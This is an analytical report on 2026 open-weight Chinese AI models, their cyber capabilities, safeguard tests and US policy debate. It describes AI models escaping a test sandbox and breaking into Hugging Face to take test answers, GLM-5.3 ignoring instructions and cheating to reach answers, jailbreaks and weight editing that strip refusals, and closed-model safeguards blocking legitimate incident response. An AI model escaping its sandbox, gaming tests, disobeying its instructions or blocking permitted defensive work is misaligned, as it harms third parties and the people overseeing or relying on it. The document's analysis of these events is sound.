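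The announcement is harder to judge. Jie Tang, Z.ai's founder, posted late on 13 June that "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone", and The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted that Z.ai had published neither weights nor benchmark results by then. The company may have hurried to take advantage of the news, but Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in July before publishing its weights, and no such news explains that delay. The model card's phrase "no regional limits, technical access without borders", quoted by SemiAnalysis, fits an order based on nationality, but it would also suit a Chinese company whose customers had never been able to buy Claude.

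Most likely, the order came by chance just as Z.ai was about to release a finished model, and Z.ai used the order as a selling point. There is no direct evidence that Z.ai changed its schedule. Still, it was a good selling point. The Context argues that open weights used to appeal to companies mainly because they were cheaper and easier to customise, and that after the order they also offered certainty of supply. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that GLM-5.2 reached the top of the open-model leaderboards within a week. It may well have done so without the order, since CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

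### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 refused

That summer, several groups tested the safeguards of the two Chinese models. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Tester | Model | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 single cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
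| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-building tasks, each lasting up to 300 turns | Refused none |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than US models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | Safeguards barely interfered; DeepSeek refused occasionally, but a few repeat attempts got past this |
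| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Exploit building and a simulated network attack | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting either |

CAISI's first result appears to conflict with SaferAI's, which The Next Web took as proof that open models were far behind on safety. The difference probably comes from how the testers worded their requests. CAISI made the criminal purpose obvious in its 30 requests because much cyber work can be either legitimate or harmful.

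The exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, the test built on Chrome flaws, and mentioned no crime. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 the flawed code and its patch. Many of the steps, such as making the program crash on purpose, are also part of ordinary debugging. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nobody states a malicious aim.

That explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differed in form. GLM-5.2 may have learned to refuse mostly from short conversations, and this training may not carry over to long tasks in which it runs commands and reads the results. Z.ai may also have chosen to allow exploit work because security professionals need it. Repeating the exploit tasks with a stated criminal purpose would help distinguish these explanations, but CAISI did not report such a test. Which explanation is correct makes little practical difference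 to an attacker, who has no reason to state a criminal purpose.

GLM-5.2 did better in some other ways. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, and publicly known attacks that hide instructions in an email or document to take over an AI agent never worked on it. CAISI ran the weights itself, so these protections were in the model and not in a filter on Z.ai's service. CAISI left the model's refusals in place for its tests but warned that users can remove them by editing the weights, a technique called abliteration.

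Fable 5's classifiers instead check what the user is asking the model to do. They should block exploit writing even if nobody mentions a crime, which addresses the weakness CAISI found in GLM-5.2. But they can also block someone who handles attack code for a good reason, as Hugging Face's staff found in July.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent uploaded a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, then collected passwords and other credentials and used them to reach several internal clusters. The agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered the public models on the site.

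Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models had carried out the breach. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left its usual classifiers off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them from its production database.

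Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had spotted the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, the staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

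The team then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and used it to reconstruct the attack in hours, a job they would normally expect to take days. Because they ran the model themselves, the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

### What the incident supports

If Fable was one of the models, it blocked log analysis and incident response, both of which Anthropic classes as benign. But the logs contained exploit code and traffic from servers controlling the attack, which belong in the blocked categories. A classifier that judges this content can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

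The government's order may have made Hugging Face's logs more likely to be blocked, because the classifier Anthropic added to get Fable back on sale flagged more harmless requests. But Hugging Face did not report which safeguard had blocked the logs.

The incident is good evidence that strict safeguards can slow a defender down during a real attack, and that a capable model nobody else can switch off is useful. Hugging Face recommends choosing and checking such a model before an emergency. This advice is sensible, though the company has an interest in giving it because it makes money from hosting open models. The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

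Willison (2026) goes further in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* and suspects that restrictions on closed models are making software less secure overall. One incident can't establish this, because nobody knows how often safeguards block investigators, and the attacks that safeguards prevent don't produce incident reports to compare it with. The attackers in this case were closed models whose developer had reduced their safeguards, so it is also no evidence of how often criminals use open weights.

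Hugging Face was also better prepared than most victims. GLM-5.2's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and few hospitals have the servers or staff to run a model that size during an attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated and said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

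Another remedy is trusted access, which lets verified defenders use a closed model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme after the break-in. If OpenAI had done so earlier, Hugging Face's team might not have needed GLM-5.2, but they would have had to send the logs to an outside company.

### The ban considered in Washington

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the same day that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By 20 July parts of the Trump administration were again thinking about restricting Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 officials had considered:

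- adding Chinese AI companies to a trade blacklist
- issuing a security warning about them
- making American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches
- using supply-chain rules against the models

Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four ideas, but some of them had since left the government.

In July 2026 the US administration considered options including sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries joined the debate. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration dropped these plans for the time being.

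David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies had brought the administration a new idea for a ban every three to five months. The source did not say which labs, so the claim is hard to check.

### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

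The industry letter that Microsoft organised, dated 24 July, responded to this threat. Its signers argued that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of similar ability. They wanted protections to address demonstrated harms and asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions". They also called distillation a normal technique and said targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying.

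Sources count the signers differently, probably because companies kept joining. The original document lists 25, Krikorian gives 35 for the same day, and PPC Land counted 77 when it covered Anthropic's reply of 27 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says the total had reached 235 by 2 August.

Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The two positions are a little awkward together but compatible, because OpenAI wanted a national framework for testing models and managing their risks, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban.

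Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics thought it wanted to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, and that his main fear was an authoritarian government building the strongest AI, whether or not it published the weights.

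Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter's points about competition and customers' control, but doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, because a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while defences against it take years.

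Both sides have a financial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out servers, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. The available cybersecurity figures partly support Amodei's doubts. Aspen Digital reports that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, less than a day after it is disclosed, while the median time to fully fix flaws on a US government list of those already under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. Aspen still concludes that the government should help defenders get AI tools rather than restrict the tools, because defenders have legitimate access to their own systems and far outnumber attackers.

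Krikorian, whose employer Mozilla signed the letter, objects to Anthropic's emphasis on control for a different reason. A closed developer can cut off only its own customers, and he argues that the people Amodei fears were never customers. This goes too far, since a criminal can open an account like anyone else. But Anthropic can do nothing about someone who downloads GLM-5.2.

Mandatory testing could also work much like a ban on the strongest open models. If testers assume that users will remove the safeguards, as the OpenAI team did with gpt-oss, an open model with dangerous abilities would fail where a closed one with the same abilities might pass. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring models to pass such tests before companies may sell them in the United States. That would affect honest American businesses most, which is Amodei's objection to a ban.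 He recognises the problem and says testing would have to be global, and include China, to work.

### A testing framework for closed models

On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. The framework explicitly avoids restricting open models after their release.

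The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so these details depend on unnamed sources. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, and that it left out the Chinese models Washington was most worried about.

Open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so a 30-day wait is significant. If the wait delayed every closed release but no open ones, the lag would shrink to about three months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because officials asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, when developers are often running their own tests. An open developer that distills closed models would also have to wait for each new one.

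The loss of Fable in June probably mattered more to customers than any review would. Aspen Digital writes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to frontier models, whether a government or the vendor cuts them off. A company that runs an open model on its own servers avoids both risks, so each restriction that applies only to closed models gives customers another reason to keep an open one available. But the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, could put open developers at a disadvantage. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down, and they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

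Open models could also gradually lead Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions. After Fable returned, the company drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks partly by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. In its example, a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would score zero today because every scanner can detect it. Similarly, Fable's classifiers are meant to block only the flaw-finding that other widely available models can't do. As open-weight models improve, more of this work moves into the category that Anthropic mostly intends to allow. The scale was only a draft, and it doesn't show that Anthropic had relaxed anything because of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

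## GLM-5.3: an open release delayed for safety, August to December 2026

In June, Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights three days after giving the model to its first customers. But when the company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted to finish testing it and strengthen its safeguards first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Wagner isn't a neutral observer, since Concordia wrote its November risk framework with Z.ai.

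### Test scores and disclosed flaws

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training and calls the cyber ability "emergent" because it grew faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. By skipping pre-training, the most expensive stage, Z.ai produced a much more dangerous model only two months after GLM-5.2.

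The table gives the results from the model card. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in real code and confirm them. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards a full exploit, and ExploitGym counts working exploits.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
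| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Baptista and Chen attribute Anthropic's scores to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable but fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 seems the more likely source of the exploit test scores, since Fable's classifiers normally block such work.

GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym by about 11 tasks out of 1,507, which is too small a margin to mean much in a single run. It had caught up with the leading closed models at finding flaws but was still well behind them at turning those flaws into attacks.

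Z.ai measured the ExploitGym time limits by converting each model's output into time at a typical speed for that model, not by elapsed time. It used 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The footnote seems to mean that a faster model gets more tokens, although noze's Italian commentary, *GLM-5.3*, interprets it as giving the models equal token budgets. Leaving aside the time spent running tools, GLM-5.3 could write about 828,000 tokens in two hours, and Kimi K3 would need six hours to write about 864,000. On those nearly equal budgets, GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits and Kimi K3 built 70, a much smaller lead than the 105 to 36 that the card shows at two hours.

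Z.ai also opened a website listing more than 2,400 security flaws that it says its GLM models have found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some are in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. The count covers several GLM models, so it doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 contributed. The company also started a programme, Open Source Shield, offering to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to its models. But maintainers were already far behind on fixing the flaws Anthropic had reported, so finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty.

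### What an 11-day delay could achieve

According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, so the delay lasted 11 days. Until then, Z.ai gave the model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments.

Even a short delay has some uses. Z.ai could correct weak refusals before anyone had a permanent copy. Partners could search their own software for flaws and fix the worst ones, and everyone else knew roughly when attackers would get the model. But 11 days is about a quarter of the 43 days that organisations typically take to fully fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

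Z.ai also released the weights before any outside evaluator had published results. CAISI published its assessment 23 days after the release, Anthropic 35 days after, and Irregular, an AI security firm, 65 days after. Z.ai may have had private results from its partners, but it could no longer withdraw the model by the time the public could read an independent test.

Deeplearning.ai's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai had announced four protections: request screening, monitoring, trusted access for the most sensitive cyber functions, and refusal training. After Z.ai released the weights, the first three applied only to its own service. The refusal training was part of the downloaded model, but users could remove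 it.

When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were published. Its trusted access scheme was therefore a real barrier for only 11 days. After that, it restricted only customers who chose Z.ai's service over running the model themselves or using another host.

The licence adds a further, narrow control. It is almost identical to the MIT licence, but it requires some companies to pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. The clause covers companies that sell access to the model as a service and have group revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months. In practice, these are the largest cloud companies. Z.ai decides what the review involves, so it could use the clause to gain a commercial advantage as well as to improve safety. The clause does not restrict attackers who run the model on rented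 servers or use a smaller host.

It also doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 321 billion parameters, which Z.ai released under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times.

### What closed developers did and why

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 within days in a blog post for security teams. He wrote that open-weight models only months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities were already available, and that the next one, due at the end of August, would probably "significantly accelerate" the threat. He linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He advised companies to clear their backlog of known flaws and give their security staff AI agents. To demonstrate, he had ChatGPT examine his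 own website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes.

Brockman cited the open release as a reason for defenders to hurry. But he said OpenAI was tightening its own safety requirements because the Hugging Face break-in had shown that the company underestimated its models.

OpenAI began giving defenders more help before Z.ai announced anything. In June it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. On 10 August it added two levels of trusted access to its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer classifiers that can block legitimate work such as investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

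OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5%, Sol with Blue access 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. OpenAI had to retrain the model to reduce those refusals, and it uses identity checks and monitoring to control use of the retrained version. Any sufficiently skilled user can do this retraining on an open-weight model.

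In its Daybreak announcement, OpenAI warned that defenders have little time as attack capabilities spread, but it didn't mention open-weight models. The announcement came four days before Z.ai's, so GLM-5.3 can't have prompted the warning unless OpenAI had advance notice. Earlier open models may have contributed to OpenAI's concern.

OpenAI also slowed some of its own work. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could no longer rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still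 on hold. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of models during training and testing. It estimated that this monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been calling for a slowdown since before GLM-5.3. In June he said that all relevant AI developers worldwide should agree to slow down or pause, citing cyber and biological risks and models that behave unexpectedly, according to ThePrint's *AI is now building itself, getting out of Human control* (2026). In late July he signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September Fortune (2026) attributed that statement to a wave of incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their developers' control. Anthropic paused external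 cyber tests of its unreleased models after discovering such incidents of its own, according to Gizmodo.

| Date (2026) | Action or appeal | Stated or reported reason | Does it cite open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Amodei calls for all developers to slow down or pause | Cyber, biology and unexpected behaviour | Not in the reported reasons |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Incidents involving rogue AI | Not in the reported reasons |
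| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Astra's possible cyber ability | No |
| 10 August | OpenAI expands Daybreak | Spread of attack capabilities | Not by name |
| Mid-August | Brockman urges companies to improve their security | The Hugging Face break-in and the next open-weight model | Yes |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses its slowdown | The break-in, Astra and rapid internal progress | No |
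| 29 September | Anthropic calls for government testing of capable models | GLM-5.3's abilities and weak safeguards | Yes |

Closed developers used GLM-5.3 to argue for better defences and for regulation, but gave other reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's two-week pause fits poorly with the idea that open competition forces closed labs to cut corners, since it came just as an open rival was catching up. However, open models were still about four months behind, so OpenAI could pause and keep most of its lead.

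### Anthropic's tests of the published weights

In Anthropic's assessment, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber abilities available to malicious users, though it could also help defenders. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) is the most detailed press account. On ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could be due to chance.

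Mythos Preview was by then nearly six months old, and newer closed models were much better. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had found that the most capable closed models built full exploits for about 20 of the test's 41 flaws. By comparison, 56 successes in 410 attempts is equivalent to fewer than six in 41. The two groups may have run the test differently, so this comparison is rough. GLM-5.3 seems to have matched the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, but not the best closed models of August. This agrees with CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind.

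In a harder internal test, models had to take full control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6, while GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. Four successes are too few to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, but they suggest GLM-5.3 could do something other open models couldn't.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit from them in a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, Flash built a working exploit from two known flaws in eight hours, for $20.40. Because security researchers ran these sessions, the results are better evidence of how much time an expert could save than of what a beginner could achieve.

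GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request, but simple techniques got it to take part in harmful work in 64% to 100% of simulated cases. The 100% figure comes from a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered to weaken its refusals. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* points out that these rates come from different test conditions and don't mean that every attempt to bypass the released model succeeds. The safeguarded Claude models resisted the same techniques, though nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights. Amazon's researchers had also found a different way around Fable's safeguards in June.

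Altering GLM-5.3's weights to remove its refusals took about 2,200 chip-hours and cost around $4,400. Refusal rates fell from more than 90% to about 3% and 2% on two sets of harmful requests, and to 12% on a third. The altered model did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few percent on some cyber tests. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues did much the same to Llama 2, a far smaller model, for less than $200. The higher price is not much of an obstacle, since several developers posted altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

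Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells closed models, wants governments to test open ones and was preparing to go public when it published the results. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* described the finding about refusals as unsurprising, since altered versions of open models are common on Hugging Face. The capability results are easier to trust because CAISI reached broadly the same conclusion 12 days earlier.

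### Irregular's tests and the problem of memory

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times, although the scenarios were not identical to those given to GLM-5.3.

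Irregular also hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which gave it a clue or confirmed what it had already found. Closed models do this too. Turning off internet access doesn't prevent it, because the code is in the training data.

This makes scores on tests built from public code harder to interpret. CyberGym uses known flaws, so some of GLM-5.3's 84.5%, and some of its rivals' scores, may come from familiarity with the programs. That familiarity would be less help to an attacker searching a company's private software, but much of the software that companies run is open source, where it does help.

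Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers. This is also a problem for defenders, because a security team needs an agent that stays within the systems it has permission to test.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

An Epoch AI study published on 29 October examined a weakness in how open-source software is updated. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the finished update reaches users, so anyone who reads a security fix in that interval can learn what is wrong with the version users are still running. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim.

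Skilled attackers have long studied fixes in this way, but the work took expertise and time. An ordinary criminal group can afford $1,000 an exploit. This also complicates the case for giving defenders a head start, because each fix they publish may help attackers until users install it. Firefox could shorten the time between publishing a fix and releasing the update, or keep security fixes private until the update is ready, though keeping them private would make its development less open.

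The study doesn't show how much the open release added, since a closed model of similar ability might do the same job. Unlike with a closed model, though, no provider can notice the activity on GLM-5.3 and close the account.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The security company Dream reported in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Z.ai had not yet published GLM-5.3's weights, so the attack did not depend on their release.

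In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers used automated tools that security professionals had built to test their own defences. They combined these with cheap, efficient open models or bought access to AI models from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks knocked services offline, and others broke into systems.

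The attackers exploited weaknesses that organisations had let build up over years, such as easily guessed passwords on systems exposed to the internet, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. They weren't using new flaws or known flaws that their victims had failed to patch. The NCSC said that AI had not made established security measures obsolete, and that basic good practice now mattered even more.

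These attacks therefore look different from what the laboratories measured. An attacker trying weak passwords on thousands of systems needs a cheap model more than a highly capable one, and many older open models would do. The rise began soon after GLM-5.3's release, but new testing tools that were free to download had also appeared during the year. Press accounts of the warning don't link the attacks to GLM-5.3. The trade in resold access also shows that account bans and identity checks were not keeping every attacker away from company-hosted models.

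The NCSC's annual report covers the 12 months to the end of August, almost entirely before the release. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC also saw Russian groups adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work instead of building their own. The NCSC expects AI mostly to expand existing methods rather than uncover new flaws.

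A good deal of this record supports the sceptics. They argued in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that such models were often costly and hard to get. GLM-5.3 has made the second point out of date, since anyone can download it and one of Anthropic's test exploits cost about $20. Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered copy takes enormous computing power. This is true of the full model, but attackers can rent servers, and volunteers had produced compressed versions of both models by early September.

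The sceptics are right about the attacks seen so far, but those attacks are weaker evidence about ones that use new exploits, because victims may take months to notice such attacks or never trace them to a particular model. New flaws also keep turning up. Shortly before the NCSC published its annual report, governments and companies were rushing out updates for two critical flaws that AI had helped find in a programming language used by 70% of websites, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

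### Whether other open developers followed

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, it offered the model through its API about 12 days before publishing the weights. It had also removed cybersecurity data from the training set. The gap between the API and weights releases is poor evidence that Moonshot was copying Z.ai, because Moonshot had also put Kimi K3 on its API before releasing the weights in July, a month before Z.ai's announcement.

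Unlike Z.ai's delay, removing the data still affects the model after people download it. It reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber ability only modestly, leaving the model slightly behind DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on Moonshot's own cyber test. But V4.1 Flash had failed every task in Anthropic's harder exploit test, so DeepSeek had less reason than Z.ai to hold its model back.

The November framework includes Z.ai's delay as an example of staged release. GLM-5.3 is also a good argument for the framework's rule on retesting after major changes in training, since it differed from GLM-5.2 only in a new round of post-training.
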